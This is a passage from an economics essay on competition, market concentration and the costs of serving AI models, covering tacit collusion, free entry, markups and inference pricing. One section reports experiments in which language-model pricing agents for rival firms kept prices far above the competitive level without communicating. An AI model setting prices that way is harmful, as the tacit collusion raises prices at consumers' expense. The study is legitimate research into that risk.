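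Switching costs protect a seller after the first purchase. A customer who would have to spend $100 on retraining and moving files to switch will pay almost $100 more than a rival charges. These costs can be very large for business software. One study that Varian cites found that installing a company-wide planning system cost eleven times the purchase price of the software. However, firms may lose much of this extra profit in advance by competing for new customers. If each new customer will bring in $100 of extra profit later, a firm can afford to charge up to $100 below cost to win that customer. Printer makers sell cheap printers and expensive ink for the same reason. Switching costs may also keep new firms out of a market.

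### Repeated dealing among a few sellers

The undercutting example treats each price cut as if the rival's response did not matter. Firms that compete for years can learn not to undercut each other. If the two software firms both charge $100, each earns about $95 million a year before fixed costs. Undercutting would earn one of them another $95 million at first, but if the rival responded by charging $5 from then on, the firm would forgo the $95 million it could have earned in each later year.

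With n equal firms, holding the high price is better than undercutting if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. Two firms need δ to be at least 0.5 and four firms need at least 0.75, so high prices are harder to sustain with more firms. A period here is the time rivals take to respond. If they can respond within a day, δ is very close to 1 and undercutting brings only a day's extra profit. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms never discuss it. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion can be legal.

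*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether language models would keep prices high in this way. Four models set prices for four competing firms: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each was its developer's cheapest model, run at the lowest available reasoning level. Each firm had a marginal cost of 1.00. The competitive price was above marginal cost, at 1.33, because the products differed slightly. The price that would maximize the firms' joint profit was 2.05.

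The models set prices for 200 rounds and could not communicate. In each round, they saw the last 20 rounds of prices, their own firm's sales and profit, and short notes they had written in the previous round. Lee told them to maximize long-run profit but did not mention coordination or reveal how customers would respond to prices. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each. The table shows eight of these combinations, using the last 50 rounds. The profit gain is 0% if firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the joint maximum.

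| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
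| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT firms earned little because they usually charged so much that many customers bought nothing. Elsewhere, high prices seem to have come mainly from the models' opening prices and from when they stopped adjusting them. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices quickly for about 30 rounds, then mostly left them alone. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next round only about one time in five.

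This is weaker than the threat of retaliation in the theory. If three firms charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round by charging 1.50, and Gemini and Claude would often not have retaliated. DeepSeek did something similar on a small scale in markets shared with Gemini, where it charged about six cents less and earned more. A more capable model might exploit such rivals much more aggressively, or it might avoid a price war because that would hurt everyone, so results from these cheap models may not apply to more capable ones. Lee also used only one prompt, and most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance. The exception is the market with one of each model, which was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

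Tacit collusion does not seem to require high opening prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found it with a small open reasoning model, in a game that started within five cents of the competitive price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), models that chose how much to produce kept average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German gas stations which found that margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

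### Testing whether a price will last

To judge whether price competition threatens the profit in a digital market, suppose that one seller cuts its price by 10%. A cut of d dollars from a price p pays if it increases the seller's sales by more than

d/(p − d − c)

A software firm that charges $100 and has a marginal cost of $5 needs about 12% more sales to make up for a 10% price cut. An AI service with the same price and a marginal cost of $45 needs about 22% more. A low marginal cost therefore makes price cuts more tempting, though it also makes each sale more profitable.

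The next step is to estimate how many customers the price cut would attract, given how much the products differ and how hard it is to compare and switch. The seller also needs enough capacity to serve them and enough time to profit before rivals match the cut. If the seller would pass the threshold under those conditions, the current price probably won't last. For nearly identical products, the price could fall to about the second-lowest marginal cost among the sellers, after subtracting from each seller's cost any profit it makes elsewhere per user. If the remaining margin per sale, multiplied by realistic sales, does not cover annual fixed costs, some sellers will eventually have to leave or find another source of income.

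A CD-ROM phone directory is very vulnerable to price competition, because a 10% discount could attract most of a rival's customers and pressing more discs is easy. A company-wide planning system is much less vulnerable. If installing one costs eleven times the price of the software, a 10% discount on the software cuts the total cost of switching by less than 1%.

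## Why low marginal cost tends to leave few firms in a market

When some sellers leave a market, the others can raise their prices, and the higher profits attract new firms. Under free entry, meaning any firm can start selling by paying the fixed cost, firms keep entering until one more could not cover that cost.

### How many firms a market can support

Suppose all firms sell the same product, and customers buy a total of Q units when the price is

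p = a − Q

Nobody buys at a price of a, and each firm has a marginal cost of c. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1838. It usually leaves firms with more profit than Bertrand competition, and it gives the same result as Kreps and Scheinkman's model, in which firms build capacity before they set prices.

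A firm that sells q units earns (p − c)q before its fixed cost. One more unit brings in p − c but lowers the price of the other q units by $1 each, so the firm stops expanding when p − c = q. With n identical firms, Q is nq, and each firm sells

q = (a − c)/(n + 1)

Since p − c equals q, each firm earns q² before its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until q² has fallen to F, which gives

n = (a − c)/√F − 1

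When a − c is 100, the market holds four firms if the fixed cost F is 400 and nine if F is 100. Cutting F by three quarters only about doubles the number of firms because each new firm also pushes down the price. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of university lecture notes, divides F by the size of the market, so four times as many customers would also raise the number of firms from four to nine.

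The formula rarely gives a whole number of firms, so those in the market usually keep some profit. In the earlier example with 4 million potential customers and a fixed cost of $60 million, two firms that compete by choosing quantities each earn $84.5 million before fixed costs. A third firm would reduce that to $47.5 million each, which is less than the fixed cost, so it stays out and the other two keep $24.5 million each. According to a formula in *Cournot Industry Performance*, a textbook chapter, the firms' combined profit after fixed costs can reach 39% of a monopolist's profit before fixed costs when there are two firms, and 20% when there are four.

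The number of firms also depends on how they expect to compete. If the two programs were identical and the firms expected to compete on price, the second firm would stay out, and the first could charge the monopoly price. The threat of a price war can therefore leave customers paying more than they would if two firms competed less aggressively.

Evidence from industries with simple products fits the basic formula. In a study of chemical products described in the UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman found that market size and sunk costs were both important in determining how many firms made each product.

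### Replacing marginal cost with fixed cost

In the formula, a lower marginal cost raises a − c, so the market can support more firms. A marginal cost near zero therefore leads to few firms only if something else comes with it, such as a higher fixed cost or tougher price competition. In the table, a is $120 and sales are in thousands of units. The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares.

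| Marginal cost | Fixed cost per firm | Firms | Price | Gross margin | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400,000 | 4 | $40 | 50% | 2,500 |
| $20 | $100,000 | 9 | $30 | 33% | 1,111 |
| $0 | $400,000 | 5 | $20 | 100% | 2,000 |
| $0 | $900,000 | 3 | $30 | 100% | 3,333 |

Firms make no profit after fixed costs in any of these markets. Customers pay $30 in both the nine-firm market and the three-firm market. Neither the HHI nor the gross margin is a reliable guide to profit or price.

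Competition alone may move a market from the first row to the last. If one of the four firms spends an extra $500,000 on software that eliminates its marginal cost, it makes a profit of $396,000, and each of its rivals loses $144,000. The rivals then have to copy it or leave. Once every remaining firm has made the switch, the market can support only three.

Mergers can also reduce the number of firms. If two of the four firms in the first row merged, they would earn $625,000 before fixed costs instead of $800,000, but they would save $400,000 by paying one fixed cost instead of two. Without that saving, the merger would reduce their combined profit. After the merger, a new firm could enter and just break even.

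Fewer firms can be better overall, because each firm has to pay the same fixed cost. With the costs in the first row, the total benefit to customers and firms is $3.2 million with four firms and $3.6 million with two. Customers would still prefer four, because with two their share would fall from $3.2 million to $2.2 million. The lecture notes credit a 1986 paper by Mankiw and Whinston with the general result that free entry can bring in too many firms. That result assumes identical products. If products differ, an extra firm also adds variety, and there may be too few firms.

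### Fixed costs that grow with the market

So far F has been the same for every firm, but a software company can choose how much to spend on improving its program. The economist John Sutton built a theory around this choice in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He distinguished the sunk costs a firm must pay to enter a market, such as the cost of a plant, from endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, which a firm chooses to pay to win customers.

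In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend a fixed total of S dollars and buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. Firms first choose their quality and then choose how much to produce. If n firms offer the same quality, each has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of that after marginal costs, so it earns S/n² before fixed costs.

Suppose a 1% improvement in quality raises a firm's fixed cost by β%. If its rivals do not respond, the improvement raises the firm's earnings by about 2(n − 1)²/n percent. Under free entry, earnings equal fixed costs, so firms stop improving their products when

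2(n − 1)²/n = β

Market size does not appear in this equation. If β is 4.5, there are four firms however much customers spend.

| Customers' total spending | Firms if the fixed cost stays at $62.5 million | Firms if they compete on quality | Fixed cost per firm if they compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | 4 | $62.5 million |
| $4 billion | 8 | 4 | $250 million |
| $16 billion | 16 | 4 | $1 billion |

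A fifth firm would lose money at any level of quality, and it would sell nothing if its quality were less than three quarters of its rivals'. The four firms make no profit because each has a gross margin of 25% and spends all of it on quality.

Customers can do well in such a market. When total spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, competition on quality makes the product 36% better at the same price. If the fixed cost stayed constant, the number of firms would double and the price would fall by 14%, a smaller gain in quality per dollar.

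Sutton compared 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated where firms advertised little, but even large markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

The theory requires that better quality mainly raises fixed costs. If a better product also costs much more to supply, firms with cheap, basic products can survive by charging less. Software meets this condition well. AI models meet it less well, because better models often need more computing power for each answer, but the theory may still help explain why few companies develop the leading ones. The theory also requires customers to agree on what counts as better. If hospitals and law firms want different features, spending heavily to attract one group does little to attract the other, and a larger market can support more specialists.

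When software becomes cheaper to write, for example because AI writes the code, the free-entry formula predicts more firms. But the number may not rise if rivals spend their savings on better programs.

### Advantages from having more users

A leading firm may also be hard to displace because it already has many users. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose a messaging service is worth $10 a year to a user, plus 50 cents for each contact who also uses it. Someone with 100 contacts on the leading service values it at $60, and values an identical new service that none of them use at $10. If the leader charges $45, this person gains $15 by staying and would gain only $10 by switching, even if the new service were free.

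That protection depends on people having to choose one service. If they can use two at once, a new one only has to be worth the trouble of installing. The protection also disappears if messages can pass between services, as they do with email. Many networks are local. A passenger in Boston gains nothing from a taxi app's drivers in Denver, so a rival can start with a single city. Similarly, ten colleagues who mostly message each other can switch together.

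Switching costs help a firm keep its existing customers but not win new ones. Suppose the leader has 1 million customers who pay $105 each and would switch only to save more than $100. A rival with the same marginal cost of $5 offers its program for $60 to 500,000 people who have never bought one. If the leader matched that price for everyone, it would lose $45 million in profit from its existing customers and gain at most $27.5 million from new ones. It earns more by leaving the new customers to the rival, which can then grow from that base.

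The leader can avoid this problem if it can offer discounts to new customers only. But then it competes for those customers on equal terms, with no help from switching costs. A rival can also pay customers' switching costs, or write a program that converts their files.

User data can also help the leader, because a firm with more users collects more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract still more users. But the benefit of extra data often shrinks quickly. When a search company estimates how often people click on a result, its typical error is at most 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 records, 0.05 with 1 million, and 0.005 with 100 million. A leader with 100 million records is therefore only slightly more accurate than a rival with 1 million.

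A rare phrase that occurs in one search out of 10 million will appear about ten times in 100 million searches, and probably not at all in 1 million. So having more data protects a market leader most when rare cases make up much of the product's value. It helps less when the data goes out of date quickly or rivals can buy or generate similar data.

### Fixed costs and superstar firms before generative AI

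*Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2024) is mainly about the shift from marginal to fixed costs. It covers the use of software and other intangible inputs, which firms can duplicate at almost no cost, across the economy except finance and a few other sectors. Software rose from 3% of US corporate investment in 1980 to 18% in recent years. The data cover 11,750 listed US firms from 1979 to 2015 and nearly 1.1 million French firms from 1994 to 2016.

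De Ridder inferred each firm's fixed costs from the equation

fixed costs/revenue = (1 − 1/markup) − profit/revenue

where the markup is price divided by marginal cost. For example, a firm with a markup of 1.25 keeps 20% of its revenue after marginal costs. If its profit is 5% of revenue, fixed costs must account for the other 15%. The equation also shows that a markup can rise without any increase in profit.

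By this measure, fixed costs grew from 13% to 23% of total costs in the US and from about 9% to 14% in France. They were also higher at firms that spent more on software. In the US, a firm with twice the software budget relative to revenue had fixed costs about 7% higher relative to revenue. But when De Ridder compared each firm with itself over time, doubling the software budget relative to revenue went with an increase of only about 1%. Most of the relationship comes from lasting differences between firms, which could have causes other than software.

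De Ridder then built a model in which some firms are better than others at using software to cut their marginal costs. When a rival invents a better product, these firms can sometimes keep their customers by charging less, which discourages others from entering. In the US version, 7.9% of new firms have intangible costs 26% lower than other firms'. Their arrival raises productivity growth for about eight years, but growth eventually settles 0.3 percentage points below its original rate. The average markup rises by 14.6 percentage points, about half the increase in the data.

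The model also reproduces most of the fall in the rate of firm entry, but this is weak evidence for the model because De Ridder chose its settings partly to match that fall. The increase in markups is a better test because he did not try to match it. However, the markup data he used for comparison are disputed, and his US estimates of fixed costs depend on the same markups.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured concentration more directly, using US census data from 1982 to 2012 on several hundred narrow industries in six sectors. In a typical manufacturing industry, the four largest firms had about 43% of sales. The share held by an industry's four largest firms rose by an average of 1.0 percentage point every five years in manufacturing, 0.75 points in services and 2.3 points in retail.

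Autor and colleagues found that workers' share of value added fell more in manufacturing industries where concentration rose more. A rise of ten percentage points in the four largest firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in workers' share over five years. They found no such link when they measured concentration by employment, which suggests that leading firms gained sales without hiring in proportion.

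"The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" suggests that industries became more concentrated because sales shifted to the most productive companies, which already had high markups. This may happen because customers become better at comparing products or because software favors large firms. The paper considers weaker competition a less likely explanation, since the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation, and similar trends appeared in Europe, where antitrust authorities were stricter. It suggests network effects as a related explanation for the dominance of companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber.

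Census industries are not the same as markets, however, because two firms in the same national industry may never compete for a customer. Miller (2024) notes in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* that concentration may be falling in more narrowly defined markets.

### The dispute over markups

The markups in De Ridder's US data come from De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They used the accounts of publicly traded US firms from 1955 to 2016. Because accounts do not include marginal cost, they estimated each firm's markup as

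markup = θ × sales/cost of goods sold

where θ is the percentage increase in output that a firm gets from using 1% more variable inputs. If a firm spends C on those inputs and produces q units, one more unit costs about C/(θq), and dividing the price by that cost gives the formula. A firm with θ of 0.85 and sales of 1.6 times its cost of goods sold has a markup of 1.36.

De Loecker and colleagues found that the sales-weighted average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while the median did not change. A minority of firms raised their markups sharply, and sales shifted towards firms whose markups were already high. Overheads rose from 15% to 21% of total costs, but average profit also rose, from about 1% of sales to 8%. The firms with the highest overheads were also the most profitable, which would not happen if free entry always eliminated profit.

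Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, applied the method to the same database and got a very different result. They found that the original code had dropped 27% of the observations, which the article did not mention. Most of these observations lacked a figure for selling, general and administrative expenses, which the main calculation does not use. Firms without that figure tended to have lower markups, and the gap grew over time.

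With those observations restored, the average still reached about the same level in 2016, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. The database counts the interest lenders receive as sales but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a cost. As a result, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

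In an October 2025 reply, De Loecker and colleagues blamed the difference on outliers in the pharmaceutical industry, where some small firms report costs but almost no sales. They argued that these firms distort the estimates of θ for a whole sector, and that their results hold under other sample restrictions and ways of handling the outliers. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire pharmaceutical industry, including firms with unusually high markups, and their results barely changed. This is a strong answer because it doesn't require deciding which firms are outliers.

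Other objections concern the method itself. Cost of goods sold may be too narrow a measure of variable costs. This matters for software because it excludes sales commissions, which appear under selling expenses. A software firm with a gross margin of 76% has sales of 4.2 times its cost of goods sold. If another 20% of its revenue went on variable selling costs, its sales would be only 2.3 times its variable costs. The results also depend on how firms are averaged. When Benkard and colleagues weighted firms by costs instead of sales, they found little or no increase in markups in the full data.

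Some economists still defend the view that market power has grown. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout argue that markups, profit rates and stock market values have all risen since 1980, in the US and elsewhere. Baker and Scott Morton, writing in ProMarket, point out that the case rests on several kinds of study, each with different weaknesses, so an error in one would not undermine the rest.

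Both sides of the dispute over the missing observations find that sales moved to firms with high markups and the highest markups increased. In Benkard and colleagues' data, markups within existing firms fell on average, so the overall average rose only because sales moved to high-markup firms. This shift in sales is therefore much better established than a large rise in markups across the economy. One would expect such a shift if firms with high fixed costs and low marginal costs were taking over more of each market, but it does not prove that software was the cause.

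### Why high gross margins often leave little profit

Listed software companies have very high gross margins, but many make no profit. In January 2026, Tunguz, a venture capital investor, collected data on 69 listed companies that sell software to businesses.

| | Gross margin | Net margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 68.7% | −9.6% |
| Median | 76.1% | −0.9% |
| 75th percentile | 81.2% | 16.1% |

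He reports that these companies spend 40–60% of revenue on sales and marketing and another 15–25% on research and development. The overall pattern is more credible than the exact numbers, which are not fully consistent. His two groups total 70 companies, and both have a median net margin below the median he gives for the whole sample, which is impossible if the two groups make up that sample.

Atlassian's loss in the second half of 2025 fits the same pattern, though it spent more on research (52% of revenue) than on marketing and sales (24%). De Ridder also found that fixed costs were especially high in the information sector, which includes software. If gross margin approximates the share of revenue left after marginal cost, his equation implies that a company with Tunguz's median margins spends about 77% of its revenue on fixed costs.

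Rivalry can produce this result even with few firms. Suppose n firms compete for a total gross profit of R, and each firm's share of it equals its share of total spending on sales and research. Each firm does best by spending

R(n − 1)/n²

so together they spend a share (n − 1)/n of the gross profit. With four firms and a gross profit of $100 million, each firm spends $18.75 million and keeps $6.25 million. If all four halved their spending, each would keep $15.6 million. But if only one did so, its share of the gross profit would fall from 25% to 14%, and it would keep just $4.9 million. At a gross margin of 76%, four firms would spend 57% of their revenue on this rivalry and nine firms would spend 68%, before any administrative costs.

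In this model, spending only moves customers from one firm to another. In practice, research also improves the product, and some marketing brings in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Tunguz found no significant correlation between net margin and revenue growth, although companies often say they accept low profits in order to grow faster. This could be because rivals' spending largely cancels out, or because some firms grow quickly by having good products and others by spending heavily. Accounting rules add to the uncertainty, since companies usually deduct research spending immediately even if it will bring in revenue for years.

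Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has few large rivals and high reported profits. According to Tunguz, its operating margin stayed between 25% and 38% from 2015 to 2025, despite strong competition from Microsoft and Google. He argues that AWS outspends its rivals on data centers instead of salespeople, and that few companies can afford to do the same. But operating margin does not account for the return investors expect on the money tied up in those data centers. A company with a 30% operating margin and $2 of data centers for every dollar of annual revenue earns 15% a year on them before tax, while a software company with the same margin may need very little capital.

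## What it costs to produce an AI model's answer

Companies that serve AI models also depend on expensive data centers, and they pay for the chips whether or not anyone is using them. The cost of an answer is mostly the cost of occupying a chip for a short time, so it depends on how many answers the chip can produce in an hour.

### From prompt to answer

When a user asks a chatbot a question, the model first reads the prompt, which includes the question, any attached files and the conversation so far. This stage is called prefill. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it uses its arithmetic capacity well. In the next stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from its memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding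 Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that the chip does only about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights, so it spends most of its time moving data.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If it runs a small model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, reading all the weights to produce one token takes 4.8 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 210 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip could do the arithmetic for about 300 users in the time it takes to read the weights once.

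Providers therefore process many users' requests together in a batch. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for everyone in the batch. In the simplest model in Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the chip time per token is the larger of

W/(bB) and A/C

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b is the number of users in the batch, A is the number of arithmetic operations per token and C is the number the chip can do per second. A larger batch reduces the first term but not the second. In the example, the two are equal at about 300 users. Until then, adding a user costs almost nothing. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the cost per token.

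Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token. This saves arithmetic, but all the weights still have to be in memory. Different users' tokens also need different weights, so a system must serve far more users at once for them to share each read of the weights from memory. Yuan and Long estimate that R1 costs $21 per million output tokens on a server with eight H100s and $0.26 on a cluster of 96.

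Their paper promotes a cheaper type of chip for small operators, and the $21 figure assumes only 16 simultaneous users. With 100 users, the cost on the same server falls to $9.41 per million tokens, but each user gets a slow six tokens per second. The cluster is still 36 times cheaper per token, but it costs about $4 million to buy and needs thousands of simultaneous users to keep it busy.

### Cost per million tokens

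The cost of tokens on any hardware is

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost / millions of tokens produced per hour

A chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, which cost $0.83 per million. At half utilization it makes 1.8 million, and the cost per million doubles to $1.67.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect of idle time on an H100 chip running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each request had a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The chip cost $6.98 an hour, based on Microsoft's list price.

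| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 seconds |

Raising the load from one request per second to 25 cuts the cost by 95%, and users would barely notice the extra wait. At around 50 requests per second, the chip reaches capacity and further requests wait in a queue. Patil used random text and turned off some common optimizations, so a well-run service should have lower costs.

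Few services can run at the cheapest point in the table, because they need spare capacity for busy periods and customers expect quick answers. Suppose a provider promises that 99% of requests will get their first token within 0.3 seconds, and sets a similar limit for later tokens. The highest load Patil tested that meets both limits is 25 requests per second, and the cost at that load is 18% higher than on a full chip. For Mixtral, a larger model, meeting the same limits nearly doubles the cost, from $0.87 to $1.67.

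A company that serves many customers can keep its chips busier, because the customers' busy periods do not all coincide. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, by lesbarclays, cites rough estimates from the investor Chris Zeoli that put utilization at 10–40% for individual customers and 60–85% for shared platforms. A million tokens from the $3 chip would cost $3.33 at 25% utilization and $1.11 at 75%.

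The hourly cost also varies a lot. Yuan and Long put the price of a server with eight H100s at $350,000. If it runs continuously for two years, the server costs $20 an hour plus about $1 for electricity, which works out to $2.60 an hour per chip. This is well under half the Microsoft price that Patil used. If the server lasted four years, the hourly cost per chip would be about $1.40.

### Context, caching and speed

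Batching is less effective when conversations are long. As a model reads and writes, it stores data about each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The chip has to read this cache along with the weights at every step, but each user has a separate cache, so one read can't serve the whole batch.

Suppose each token of context (the prompt and the answer so far) adds 0.1 megabytes to this cache in the 8-billion-weight model. The table shows the most an H100 could produce and the cost at $3 an hour, ignoring the time it takes to process prompts.

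| Users in the batch | Context per user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 208 | $4.01 |
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 197 | $4.23 |
| 50 | 1,000 tokens | 7,976 | $0.10 |
| 50 | 10,000 tokens | 2,538 | $0.33 |

Making the context ten times as long raises the cost by only 6% with one user, because the chip still spends most of its time reading the weights, but more than triples it with 50 users. Long contexts also limit the batch size. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 16, leaving room for 640 users with 1,000 tokens each or 64 users with 10,000.

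Providers can save on prefill by keeping the cache after an answer is finished. If the next prompt starts with the same text, as it does when a conversation continues, the model processes only the new part. Patil notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reduce the price of repeated input by roughly 90%. But the saved cache takes up memory, and the chip still has to read it for every token of the new answer.

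Users can also pay for speed. Amazon sells priority service, and Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" with Claude Opus 4.6. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in its *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. If a chip costs $3 an hour, that would raise the cost per million tokens from $0.14 to $4.17. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) attributes the higher cost of fast service to reserving capacity that other users could have shared.

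### Short-run and long-run marginal cost

The marginal cost of an answer depends on whether the provider has idle chips. Figures in Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) imply that a new Nvidia GB300 costs about $2.76 an hour over four years: $2.36 for the equipment, 25 cents for operations and 15 cents for electricity. If the chip produced 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost 77 cents, including 4 cents for electricity.

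When a provider has idle chips, its short-run marginal cost is at most those 4 cents per million tokens, because it has already paid for the equipment and staff. A provider that expects lasting growth has to buy more chips, so its long-run marginal cost is the full $0.77, or about twice that if the new chips are busy only half the time. Long-run cost is the appropriate value of c in the cost function when comparing AI with ordinary software over several years.

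Marginal cost is different when every chip is busy, because the provider has to turn away one request to accept another. Suppose customers pay $5 per million tokens. Accepting a new million-token request does not change the provider's bills, but it loses the $5 from the request it turns away, so it should not sell that capacity for less. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) calls this extra cost a scarcity rent, and adds that users who get a poor answer may ask again, which makes the shortage worse.

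If the provider accepts every request instead, users wait longer. In Patil's test, raising the load from 50 to 100 requests per second added two seconds to the typical user's wait and produced almost no extra tokens. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) therefore counts the delay a query imposes on other jobs as part of its marginal cost.

The same million tokens may cost a provider 4 cents at night and $5 in the afternoon. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that an unused hour of chip time is lost, although some customers can wait for their answers. This makes it worthwhile to discount work that can run at quiet times, and AI companies commonly charge about half price for requests that do not need an immediate answer.

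The difference between short-run and long-run cost also gives owners of old chips an advantage. Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data that a chip reads from memory, because the speed of these reads largely determines how fast the chip can decode. An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs $0.054 per petabyte, and a new GB300 costs $0.174. At any price between the two, only the owner of the old chip makes money. The advantage is smaller where electricity supply is limited, because newer chips can read more data per watt and may be a better use of the available power.

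According to Matsuoka, contract prices for DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. The price increase raises the long-run cost of tokens but doesn't affect the short-run cost of using chips that a provider already owns.

### DeepSeek's 545% profit

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its serving costs for one day in early 2025. As described in The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. They found 56.3% of the input in a cache. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

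226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

It then calculated what it would have earned by charging its full R1 prices for every token.

| Type of token | Amount | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input found in cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

Revenue would total about $562,000, which is $475,000 more than the cost. That profit would be 545% of the cost and 85% of revenue. Direct costs would therefore be about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, almost the same as Atlassian's 16 cents.

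Atlassian actually collected its revenue, whereas DeepSeek said it earned far less than its theoretical revenue because it offered its website and app for free, charged less for its V3 model and gave discounts at night. It did not say how much it earned. It would have needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover its $87,072 cost. At 25%, its profit would have been 61% of the cost.

The $87,072 cost is incomplete too, because it covers only the assumed rent for the chips, not training, research or staff. It also leaves out most of the cost of idle time, because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night. At the busiest time it used 278 servers, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025). A company with no other use for those servers would have had to pay for all of them all day, reducing the profit to 426% of the cost. With the original number of servers but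 a rental price of $4 per chip, the profit would have been 223% of the cost. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) reasonably describes the figures as showing only a potential path to high profits.

The disclosure is more useful as evidence of marginal cost. Each server handled about 73,700 tokens per second when reading prompts and 14,800 when writing answers. At $16 an hour per server, that comes to about $0.06 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would have cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

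Larger models can cost much more. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At $7, the same 500-token answer would cost about a third of a cent. This estimate comes from PitchBook, an investment research firm, so it is less reliable than DeepSeek's own data. At either cost, a short answer is cheap enough to give away to some users, but a very long task may not be.

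### Why agents cost more

An AI agent works on a task in many steps. It might open a file, edit it, run a test and then decide what to do next. At each step, the model usually receives the whole history of the task again. If each step adds k tokens, the total input over n steps is

k(1 + 2 + ... + n) = kn(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, a 50-step task ends with a context of 100,000 tokens, but the model has received 2.55 million input tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

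At $5 per million tokens, caching cuts the cost of the agent's input from $12.75 to $1.73 if repeated input is billed at a tenth of the normal price. That is still about 170 times the one-cent cost of a single question with a 2,000-token prompt. If all token prices fell by 90%, a user who switched from single questions to 50-step agents would still pay about 17 times as much per request as before.

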